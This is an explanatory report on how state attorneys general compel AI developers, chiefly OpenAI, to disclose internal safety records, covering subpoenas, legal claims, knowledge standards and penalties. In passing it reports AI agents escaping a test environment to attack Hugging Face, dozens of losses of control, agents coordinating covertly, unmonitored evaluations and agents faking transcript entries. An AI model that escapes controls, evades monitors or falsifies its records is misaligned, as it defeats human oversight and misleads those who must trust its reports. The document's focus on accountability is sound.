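# State attorney general litigation as a way to expose what AI developers knew about risks

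## What a state attorney general can demand and what AI developers keep on file

US state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, can order a company to hand over its internal records and can sue it on the public's behalf. In 2026 more than forty of them used one or both of these powers against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT.

Investigations by state attorneys general bear on who can make an AI developer disclose its test results. For example, any developer might find in testing that a new model can help a novice break into computer networks, then tell the public that the model's risks are low and well managed.

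A state attorney general can order an AI developer to produce records of its internal tests before filing any lawsuit. Congress and a few federal agencies have similar powers. A customer can get these records only by suing and getting the suit past a judge's first review. Outside researchers can run their own tests on the released model, but it may behave differently from the version the developer tested, and their results can't show who inside the company read what.

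### The office and its main law

An attorney general's duties range from advising state agencies to bringing civil suits for the state, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do*. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, as States United's *State Attorneys General & Your Wallet* notes, and the rest are appointed. The office is therefore political, but pressure on OpenAI has come from both parties. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to the company in August 2026 were all Republicans, while the attorneys general of California and New York, who have subpoenaed it, are Democrats.

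State attorneys general mainly use consumer-protection statutes that ban unfair or deceptive business practices, known as UDAP laws. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101*, these laws are very broad and let a state seek court orders, fines and refunds for consumers. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026), a set of law school readings, notes that every state has authorized its attorney general to enforce one. These laws can apply to an AI company even if they don't mention AI. If the developer in the example told customers that its model was safe, the state will ask whether that was misleading, and the unpublished test becomes evidence.

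Broad laws also give whoever is attorney general a lot of discretion. The casebook's reading list includes a 2024 *Texas Tribune* article about the Texas attorney general stretching consumer-protection law to pursue political targets.

### The five stages of a case

A case often opens with a preservation demand, a letter telling a company to keep records that may matter later. OpenAI received one dated August 3, 2026, after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The signatories, writing on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), listed eleven categories of material to keep and warned that failing to do so could bring penalties for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. OpenAI did not have to hand over anything at this point.

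A civil investigative demand, which some states call an investigative subpoena, is compulsory. It can cover documents and, in many states, sworn statements and written answers to questions, according to *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands*, the law firm Kelley Drye's advice to businesses. The state needs only a minimal allegation to issue one and can keep its investigation confidential, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022).

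State attorneys general have served OpenAI with several subpoenas. On June 12, New York served one for a coalition of 42 states, seeking information about advertising and how the company keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). In August, Alabama issued a subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in. California followed in late September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*).

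A complaint starts a lawsuit and sets out what the state alleges, before any court has found any of it true. Florida filed one against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) bases its account of OpenAI's safety reviews largely on press reports, interviews and court testimony, which shows that a state can sue without the company's files. The complaint combines a consumer-protection claim with one for public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. California sued in November, partly over how little its subpoenas had produced.

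After the state files its complaint, each side can use discovery to compel the other to produce documents and testimony, and a judge settles their disputes. A state that got little from its earlier demand can try again, this time with a court to enforce its requests.

The case then ends in a trial or, far more often, a settlement. Many settlements are consent judgments, which the court enters as its own orders and can punish a company for violating. But an attorney general can also settle without filing a complaint, in which case the company's records may never come before a judge.

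### Exposure to the state, the court and the public

When people say that litigation "brought out" a document, they may mean that the state's lawyers read it, that a judge or jury saw it, or that anyone can now look it up. Three legal devices largely keep these events separate.

Privilege is the right to withhold lawyer-client communications and material prepared for litigation. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A company can withhold an email asking its lawyer about a failed test, but it cannot withhold the test results by attaching them to the email. Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud.

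A protective order is a court order limiting who may see records that a party produces in discovery. The two sides often agree on its terms, and many orders let a company mark a document confidential without a judge reading it first. The state's lawyers can then use the document in their case, but they cannot give it to a reporter.

Sealing keeps a court filing, or part of it, from public view. It normally requires a judge's approval. If the judge seals only some passages, the public gets a copy with those passages blacked out.

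Records that an attorney general obtains from a developer may never become public. Nebraska's statute on civil investigative demands, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the attorney general present the documents obtained through these demands in court, but trade secrets require the court's approval after notice to the company. If a developer's test method is a trade secret and the court withholds approval, the state's lawyers could have the method but be unable to show it to a jury. Exhibits that do reach the judge may stay under seal for years. The tobacco companies' internal files did become public, passing from Minnesota's lawyers to a courtroom and then to a searchable archive.

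The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts on the public record an admission by OpenAI that it lost control of its AI agents over 80 times during testing. (An agent is a model that acts on its own, running commands and using tools.) California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and sent only public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is right, the state's lawyers lack the files that would explain those incidents.

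Records can also become public before a state obtains them. Florida quotes OpenAI's general counsel from a *New Yorker* article. When asked about legal advice that Altman had cited for skipping a safety review, the general counsel answered, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression."

### The records a developer holds

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gives the fullest public picture of what a state might ask for. Its sixteen requests to OpenAI cover the July break-in and the testing that led to it, similar incidents, safety measures, oversight policies and staff complaints. The main records, listed below, are based on those requests and on what developers have disclosed about their own procedures.

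| Record | What it holds | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Scores and write-ups from tests for dangerous abilities or behavior | That the company measured a danger, and on what date |
| Raw transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did during a test | Whether the write-up was fair, and what staff would have seen had they looked |
| Drafts of safety reports | Earlier wordings, comments and edits | That someone cut or softened a finding, and who did it |
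| Incident records | Logs, reports and messages about harm or near misses | That the danger had already left the laboratory, and how often |
| Monitoring logs | Output of the systems that watch models at work | Whether an alert went off and whether anyone answered it |
| Safety-committee minutes | What reviewers saw, asked and decided | How high in the company a warning got |
| Release decisions | Sign-offs, and judgments on whether a model crossed a danger threshold | That the company went ahead with the finding in hand, or against its own policy |
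| Staff messages | Chats, emails and complaints | What particular people believed at the time |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Findings of testers from other organizations | That someone independent had told the company |

Transcripts matter because a score depends on what the testers chose to count. Testers may correctly report that a model failed to complete a simulated attack when the transcript shows it finished every step but the last. Drafts matter for a similar reason, since a reader could use them to trace a statement about risk from first draft to publication. Alabama's lawyers asked for all earlier versions of any document OpenAI produces, and defined every non-identical version as a separate document. They also asked for everything in OpenAI's possession regardless of who prepared it, which would include an outside evaluator's report.

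Monitoring logs may be incomplete. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticized the company's restructuring. A demand for monitoring logs from those evaluations would therefore produce nothing. The missing logs are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew, but much better evidence of how carefully it monitored its models.

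OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of its nonprofit board, can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain points out that details of when and why are missing. The committee's minutes would provide those details.

An attorney general cannot obtain records that were never written. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 and then took him back, the company commissioned an outside inquiry into his conduct. Florida alleges, again based on press reports, that no written report of the inquiry exists. If a record was destroyed, Alabama's instructions require OpenAI to say who destroyed it, when, and why. Such instructions can do little about the chilling effect, the tendency of companies to stop recording or studying things because they fear legal consequences.

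### What the public gets instead

Developers publish safety information, some of which the law now requires. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

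The public sees less of what developers learn about models they use only internally. Developers send summaries of those risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act now works in much the same way, but the summaries go to a different state agency, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As first signed, the act went further and required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the test, as the National Law Review described before the legislature amended it.

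SB 53 requires AI developers to report only some incidents to the state. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt and there is no catastrophic damage, it must report only when a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and materially raises catastrophic risk as a result. Many of the 80-odd losses of control that California cites could fall outside these criteria.

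When developers redact information from a published document, SB 53 also requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years. The duty doesn't cover material that was never in the published document, such as a transcript that nobody summarized or a paragraph that an editor deleted from the second draft. For those records, a state has to rely on its own preservation demand and on the general rules against destroying evidence.

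### When a company "knows"

The law usually treats whatever employees learn in the course of their jobs, about matters within their responsibility, as the company's knowledge. Under that rule, a single engineer who runs an evaluation and reads an alarming result may be enough for the company to count as knowing about it.

Courts disagree about whether a company knows something when the knowledge is split among its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities-fraud case, another appeals court refused to do this and looked at the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the statement. The difference matters for an AI developer where one team runs the tests, another writes the safety report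 and an executive approves it. Under the first approach, the company knew what these people knew collectively, but under the second, the state needs a record showing that the person who approved the report's milder wording had seen the test. An email's list of recipients can therefore be as important as the test itself. Alabama's definitions count anyone copied or blind-copied on a message as a party to it.

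The degree of knowledge a state has to prove depends on the claim it brings. Actual knowledge means that someone was aware of the problem, as when an executive reads a bad test result and approves a statement that contradicts it. Reckless disregard means that someone saw a serious risk of being wrong and went ahead without finding out, as when an executive hears that early results look bad and publishes before the final ones arrive. "Should have known" requires no awareness, only that a reasonably careful company would have discovered the problem, so a state can prove it with a transcript that sat unread on a server.

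*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the testing organization METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a company knows about a danger that a monitoring model flagged if no human opened the alert. The traditional rule looks for a person who was aware of the danger, so the unopened alert would be evidence only that the company should have known.

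Whether OpenAI knew of the danger before the Hugging Face break-in depends on what it is said to have known. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May that agents were passing messages to one another on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". According to California, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack in July. These accounts can all be true. The fifteen attorneys general wrote that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks", which implies that it should have known. That is much easier to support than a claim that anyone foresaw the attack.

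It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier trouble. SB 53 may make that kind of gap rarer. It requires large developers to give staff who work on the risk of critical incidents an anonymous reporting channel, and to share their reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. A director who has received a report will find it hard to claim ignorance of its contents, and a state can also ask for the report.

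## Choosing a legal claim that turns on what the company knew

A state chooses its claims before it has seen most of the company's records, and that choice limits which records it can get later, because a party in discovery can usually compel only records relevant to a claim or defense in the case. Florida's courts adopted that limit in 2025, along with a rule that the burden of a request must be proportional to the needs of the case.

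If a claim doesn't depend on what the company knew, the company's lawyers can argue that emails about who read a test result are irrelevant. If it does, those emails are central, but the state loses if it can't prove that anyone knew. Attorneys general often avoid both problems by bringing a claim they can win without proving knowledge and asking for penalties that depend on it. The emails are then relevant, and if the state can't prove knowledge, it loses only the penalties.

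### Deception and unfairness

To prove deception in Florida, the state must show a statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The state does not have to prove what the company knew or intended, so an honest mistake in a safety report can be deceptive. Many states also ask whether the statement was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' decisions.

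What a company knew can affect the penalties a court sets. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Kentucky allows up to $2,000 for each willful violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, willful or not, but the judge considers willfulness when setting the amount. A state suing under any of these laws has a reason to investigate what people at the company knew and when.

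In a deception case, the state can seek records that show whether the company's public statements were true. If a developer advertises that its model refuses to help build weapons, the state can ask for the refusal tests. It has a weaker argument for files about dangers the company never mentioned, unless it also alleges a deceptive omission, which extends the claim to any serious danger the company kept quiet about.

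Companies usually defend themselves by arguing that the statement didn't matter. They may call it puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to be true or false. Florida's complaint quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a judge might well consider puffery. A sentence about how a company runs its tests is specific enough to be false, but the developer can reply that it was publishing research, not selling anything. California's Supreme Court took a broad view of selling in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), treating Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech because the company was telling customers facts about its own operations. A developer's account of its own test procedures looks similar.

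An unfairness claim does not require a false statement. Under the usual test, the state must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that was not outweighed by benefits. Knowledge is not an element here either, but weighing harms against benefits makes records relevant that might not matter to a deception claim, such as those showing how often the harm happened, what a safeguard would have cost, and whether someone on staff proposed one. Florida alleges that OpenAI's unfair practices include offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing." If the judge lets that allegation stand, OpenAI will struggle to argue that its testing program is irrelevant.

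### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the state must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm. It is enough that the company should have known about the risk. Gross negligence requires more, roughly a conscious disregard for other people's safety. To prove it, Florida needs evidence of what Altman and others at OpenAI had heard about the risk before they acted.

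Strict liability for a defective design doesn't depend on how careful the maker was. A court may ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits and a safer design was available. The maker's knowledge is formally irrelevant, but the search for a safer design leads to versions that engineers tested and rejected. Failure to warn, a separate claim, usually requires that the maker knew of the danger or could have discovered it with the science of the time.

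These claims work better for injured people than for states, because an attorney general has to show a loss to the state itself or persuade the judge that the office can sue for harm to the state's residents. There is also a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued it is not when asking a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If courts agree, Florida will probably lose its product claims and its best argument for obtaining rejected designs. Its consumer-protection claims would survive that ruling, because the statute covers services as well as goods.

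### Public nuisance

A nuisance claim can cover people who never bought anything from the company or read its advertising, such as the users of a platform that an escaped model attacked. States also like that a court can order the defendant to pay for cleaning up the problem.

California courts set a strict knowledge requirement for this claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten cities and counties sued three former makers of lead paint in the name of the people of California. The appeals court held that the plaintiffs had to prove the companies promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they actually knew, rather than merely should have known, the hazard this would create. The case therefore relied heavily on very old records. One company's internal publication had called white lead a deadly poison in 1900, and in the 1920s the trade association's scientists had described the danger to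 children at a conference. The appeals court allowed the trial judge to infer knowledge from such evidence, without a memo from each company's president. It upheld liability but limited the cleanup to homes built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

Nuisance claims over opioids have fared worse. Oklahoma dropped its other claims against Johnson & Johnson before trial and won $465 million on nuisance alone in 2019. The state's Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product, partly because the maker no longer controls the product after the sale. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of products. The ruling undid a $650 million award to two counties against the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and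 Walmart.

Neither decision applies neatly to AI. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it or switch it off at any time, so the Oklahoma decision's point about control is much weaker, though it would still apply to a model whose weights the developer has publicly released. Ohio's statute protects sellers of products, so a developer that insists its chatbot is not a product will find it awkward to ask for that protection.

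In both opioid cases, the plaintiffs lost their awards on a point of law, but only after a full trial had put testimony and the companies' internal documents into evidence. A state that loses on the same point at the start of a case, when the company asks the judge to dismiss it, gets no discovery. An attorney general who wants the records should therefore bring at least one claim besides nuisance that is almost certain to survive a request to dismiss.

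### The frontier-AI statutes

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it tests for such risks and responds to them, and it may not misstate whether it is following that framework.

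The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is good for lonely teenagers would fall outside the law.

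Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. The penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report a critical incident to the state, and breaking the developer's own framework. The state keeps incident reports confidential.

The ban on false statements does not mention knowledge, but it exempts any statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that uses this defense will probably have to prove it by showing what its staff believed and why. To do so, it may need to give the court internal evaluations and discussions that the state would have to force it to produce in a deception case. The exemption doesn't cover breaches of the framework, so a developer that promised a safeguard and skipped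 it can be liable even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned only knowing falsehoods, but the amended act uses language close to California's. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws leave a large gap because they apply only to frontier models. A false statement about a smaller model, even a dangerous one, falls under the older consumer-protection laws.

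### How Florida alleges knowledge

Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Altman has ten counts. Four are under the consumer-protection statute, and the rest are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they have reason to think are true but cannot vouch for. The state is therefore much less sure of what happened inside the company than of what OpenAI told the public.

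Some of Florida's evidence of knowledge comes from OpenAI's own publications. The company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 warned that the model, if given unsafe input, might give advice on committing crimes. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update to a later model, GPT-4o, had made it "overly supportive but disingenuous". These documents are good evidence that OpenAI knew of the problems but poor evidence that it hid them, because both were public. They therefore support a negligence claim better than a deception claim, unless Florida can show that the advertising reached people who would never read a technical report.

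The allegations about GPT-4o's release in 2024 are more serious but less well supported. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to one day before a Google release and squeezed months of testing into a week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. These allegations rely on press accounts that quote employees. Records of the test schedule, the request for more time and the reply would settle most of this. Florida has a strong argument for getting them because it alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate.

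Other allegations do less to show what the company knew. Florida quotes Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". The quote shows that he feared AI in general, long before ChatGPT existed, but not that he knew a chatbot might coach a teenager in self-harm. The lead-paint court asked whether the companies knew of the particular hazard that hurt people, and a Florida judge may ask the same.

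The fraud count has a different weakness. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" may not be enough. In *Johnson v. Davis* (1985), the Florida Supreme Court listed the speaker's knowledge that the statement was false among the elements of fraud. The state's children's-privacy count borrows a federal rule that requires actual knowledge, so Florida alleges there, on information and belief, that OpenAI actually knows that children under 13 use ChatGPT. OpenAI's internal estimates of its users' ages matter a great deal to that count.

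Florida disclaimed any federal claim to stay in state court, but the defendants moved the case to federal court. In July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon while the state sought its return (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The dispute over which court should hear the case took up most of the summer, and by mid-September a federal judge had sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

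On September 28 Florida asked the Highlands County court to halt OpenAI's development of new models, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The attorney general argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The request may be unlikely to succeed, but it changes which records are relevant. The June complaint was mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users. The new request also puts OpenAI's current control over its unreleased models at issue, and gives Florida a reason to ask for incident records from OpenAI's laboratories.

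### How Kentucky alleges knowledge

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, on January 8, 2026. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The complaint (Kentucky Attorney General's Office, 2026) also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and alleges that they already knew of the danger from a previous job.

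Both founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. Kentucky alleges that Google declined to release LaMDA because of unresolved safety concerns, that the founders knew this, and that they left to sell something similar. It also cites a February 2022 paper on LaMDA as the founders' endorsement of minimum safety objectives. It alleges that they launched Character.AI that September without finishing the work needed to meet those objectives.

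Kentucky pleads on information and belief what each founder personally knew, and its public evidence is weak in places. It alleges that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". But in the 2023 interview it quotes, Shazeer said only that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", and called it "a matter of risk". A defense lawyer would argue that Shazeer meant the risk to Google's reputation. Google's internal discussions of LaMDA could show whether he did, but Google isn't a defendant, so Kentucky would need a third-party subpoena to get them.

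Unlike Florida, Kentucky had some of the company's internal documents before it sued, including what appear to be incident records. The complaint describes an email that a user sent to the help center on March 14, 2025, and a complaint from a minor on June 8, 2025. The dates are public, but the state has blacked out what the users reported, as well as passages about what chatbots encouraged users to do.

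A Kentucky statute restricts what the attorney general can disclose from an investigation, and the office had also signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. The office's lawyers took no position on the redactions but reserved the right to challenge them. For now, the judge can see much better evidence of what the company knew than the public can.

### Whether these allegations survive a motion to dismiss

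A company's first chance to keep its records out of discovery is a motion to dismiss the case. Rulings in two other cases suggest that general allegations of knowledge are often enough to defeat such a motion.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a private suit against Character Technologies proceed, including a claim under the consumer-protection statute that Florida is now using against OpenAI. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Tech Justice Law, which worked on the case for the dead boy's mother, stresses that the judge also found enough in the complaint to support an allegation that Google had actual knowledge of the chatbot's harms. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had that knowledge.

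Kentucky sued TikTok under the same consumer-protection act it used against Character Technologies. TikTok moved to dismiss, arguing among other things that Kentucky had not met the rule for pleading fraud, which requires a plaintiff to describe the circumstances of a fraud in detail but allows general allegations about what someone knew. The Scott Circuit Court rejected the motion in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The judge found that Kentucky had alleged enough to show that TikTok's executives misrepresented its content moderation and safety, according to LEX 18's *Judge clears way for Kentucky AG's TikTok lawsuit to proceed*. The ruling came in February 2026, thirteen months after TikTok filed the motion, and a state that has no documents when it sues may wait that long to get any.

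### One sentence under each claim

Suppose a developer publishes a safety report with the sentence "tests run in isolated, monitored environments". The table shows what the state would have to prove under each legal claim and which internal records would help prove it.

| Claim | What the state has to show | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The sentence would mislead a reasonable consumer | Network settings of the test machines, logs of outside connections, lists of tests that ran without a monitor |
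| Deception, with willful penalties | The company knew or should have known this | The same records with their dates, alerts sent to staff, comments on drafts |
| Unfairness | Poor isolation caused harm that people could not avoid and no benefit outweighed | Incident records, estimates of the cost of better isolation, rejected proposals |
| Negligence | A careful developer would have isolated or watched the tests better | Near-miss reports, security reviews, staff warnings |
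| Defective design | The product itself was unsafe | Few, since the sentence describes the laboratory and not the product |
| Public nuisance under California's rule | The company went ahead while actually knowing the hazard | Messages that reached decision-makers before the tests began |
| SB 53, false statement | The sentence was materially false about catastrophic risk or its management | Risk assessments, and whatever the developer offers to prove good faith |
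| SB 53, broken framework | The framework promised isolation or monitoring and the developer did not provide it | Monitoring logs, sign-offs, approved exceptions |

Either "isolated" or "monitored" could be false on its own. A test machine might have no route to the internet except through one server that installs software, and engineers could honestly call that isolated until a model found a way through it. The state would then have to prove that someone had pointed out the weakness. "Monitored" is easier to check because it depends on whether a monitor ran on a given test. If a developer had published our example sentence about tests like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, an admission like OpenAI's about its missing monitors would be strong evidence that the sentence was false.

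The developer will probably reply that most of its tests were isolated and monitored. If an early draft of its statement began "most tests run" and someone deleted "most", the state has evidence that the overstatement was deliberate. If the wording never changed and the writer didn't know that some tests were exceptions, the state can still prove deception but will find it harder to show that anyone lied.

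Under consumer-protection law, a harder question is whether the sentence about isolating tests matters to an ordinary customer. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to have read the safety report, and may not have chosen the product because of how its maker isolates its tests. A business that buys the model for its own software can more plausibly say it relied on the sentence. Under SB 53, the state does not have to show that the sentence misled a consumer, so in California that law offers the better claim, provided that the model is large enough and the judge accepts that isolating tests is part of managing catastrophic risk. A state without such a law has to make the consumer-protection case.

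### Counting violations

The number of violations usually matters more than the maximum penalty for each. Suppose our developer printed the sentence in four documents and 20,000 people in Florida read at least one of them. Florida's statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation.

If the court counts each document as one violation, the most it can impose is 4 × $10,000 = $40,000. If it counts each reader, the maximum is 20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million. The law and the falsehood are the same in both cases, but the smaller penalty would be negligible to the company.

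The second figure also depends on what the company knew, because Florida's penalty applies only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If the first log of a test machine reaching the internet dates from after 15,000 people had read the sentence, and nothing earlier should have alerted the company, only the remaining 5,000 readers count and the maximum falls to $50 million. The log's date could therefore lower the maximum by $150 million in this example, so both sides have good reason to fight over it. The state would also want the company's web traffic records to count readers, even though those records have nothing to do with safety.

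Courts rarely impose the maximum penalty, and they have discretion over how to count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, and charged $1,250 for each, half the maximum. Counted that way, violations of an old consumer-protection law can bring far larger penalties than SB 53, under which four false documents would cost at most $4 million if each counts as one violation. If each document also counts as one violation under Florida's law, SB 53's maximum is a hundred times Florida's.

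## Preserving records and writing the demand for them

The date on a log can change a penalty by millions of dollars, but only if the log still exists when the state asks for it. Some AI records last only weeks, so an attorney general has to make sure the records are preserved first and then write a demand that covers them.

### The preservation demand

A company has to keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if no one has asked it to. A preservation demand mainly fixes the latest date on which that duty could have begun, so if logs are lost afterward, the company can't claim it had no warning.

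The penalties for losing records are milder than preservation letters tend to imply. State rules vary, but a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a company only if it meant to keep them from the other side. If the company was merely careless, the judge can only repair the harm. In Epic Games's antitrust suit against Google, the company's employees had left many chats on a setting that erased them after 24 hours, and in 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google.

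The August 3 letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General's Office and fourteen others shows how such a demand works and where it can fall short. Some of its eleven categories concern the Hugging Face break-in, including how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model involved, and any internal review or public statement about it. Others cover earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, tests that push models toward complex attacks, and notes in which an agent explained how to escape the company's controls. The rest cover testing policies, staff requests for more safeguards, and the people who knew about any of this. In several categories, the attorneys general quoted OpenAI's own blog post or a Reuters report, which makes it hard for the company to claim it didn't know which events they meant.

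The signatories also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests that push models toward complex attacks until it could show it could run them safely, but a letter can't compel either. They did not ask for what would have helped them most, a reply by a fixed date listing the automatic deletions OpenAI had switched off.

### What makes a demand valid

A civil investigative demand is legally binding. Courts usually decide whether a company must obey one using the test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). In that case, salt producers refused to give the Federal Trade Commission reports showing how they were complying with its order to stop certain pricing practices. The Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence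 that anyone broke the law, and its demand can be valid even if it comes from "nothing more than official curiosity". In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court added that complying must not be unreasonably burdensome.

Many state courts apply the same test, and California's Supreme Court adopted it for the attorney general's subpoenas in 1961. State statutes can require more. Florida's attorney general needs reason to believe that someone has violated the consumer-protection law. In Texas, the demand must name the statute whose alleged violation is under investigation and describe the documents specifically enough for the company to identify them. California's investigative-subpoena law, in its Government Code, is looser and lets the attorney general demand documents, send written questions and examine witnesses on any subject within the office's jurisdiction.

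Alabama issued its subpoena to OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the purpose is to find out whether OpenAI's failure to ensure safety broke consumer-protection law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that none of the sixteen requests mentions Alabama consumers, and calls this OpenAI's obvious line of attack. That objection is fairly weak under *Morton Salt*, because the state only has to show that the records bear on a subject it may investigate. If OpenAI told customers everywhere that it tests its models safely, it also told Alabamians, so records of that testing would bear on the state's investigation.

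The request for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing is easier to challenge. It has no start date, so it reaches back to the company's founding in 2015, and "any concern" could include a remark in a chat channel. A judge would probably narrow it to a few years and to concerns that staff raised with a manager or a safety team. Two other requests, for earlier break-ins and earlier use of stolen logins by OpenAI's agents, also have no start date, but agents capable of these acts are so recent that this adds little to OpenAI's burden.

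### Written questions and sworn testimony

Written questions can get at facts that no document records, such as how many tests ran without a monitor, and commit the company to an answer. Alabama included four such questions among its sixteen requests, asking who took part in the July testing, which networks and accounts the break-in involved, what safety measures were in place, and who had complained.

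The Alabama Attorney General's Office also attached an affidavit for OpenAI to return with the documents. The signer must swear that they searched diligently, withheld nothing except on grounds of privilege, and gave answers that are complete to the best of their knowledge. They must also list everyone who could testify to this, which gives the state its first list of witnesses.

The affidavit requires the signer to swear that the documents are "authentic, genuine, and what they purport to be", which is awkward for an AI developer because its agents' transcripts may contain false entries. METR arranged an outside review of the July incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when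 they had run another. The fakes the reviewers found were small and easy to spot. Such a transcript is still a genuine company record, but it is inaccurate, and a careful signer would say so in a note.

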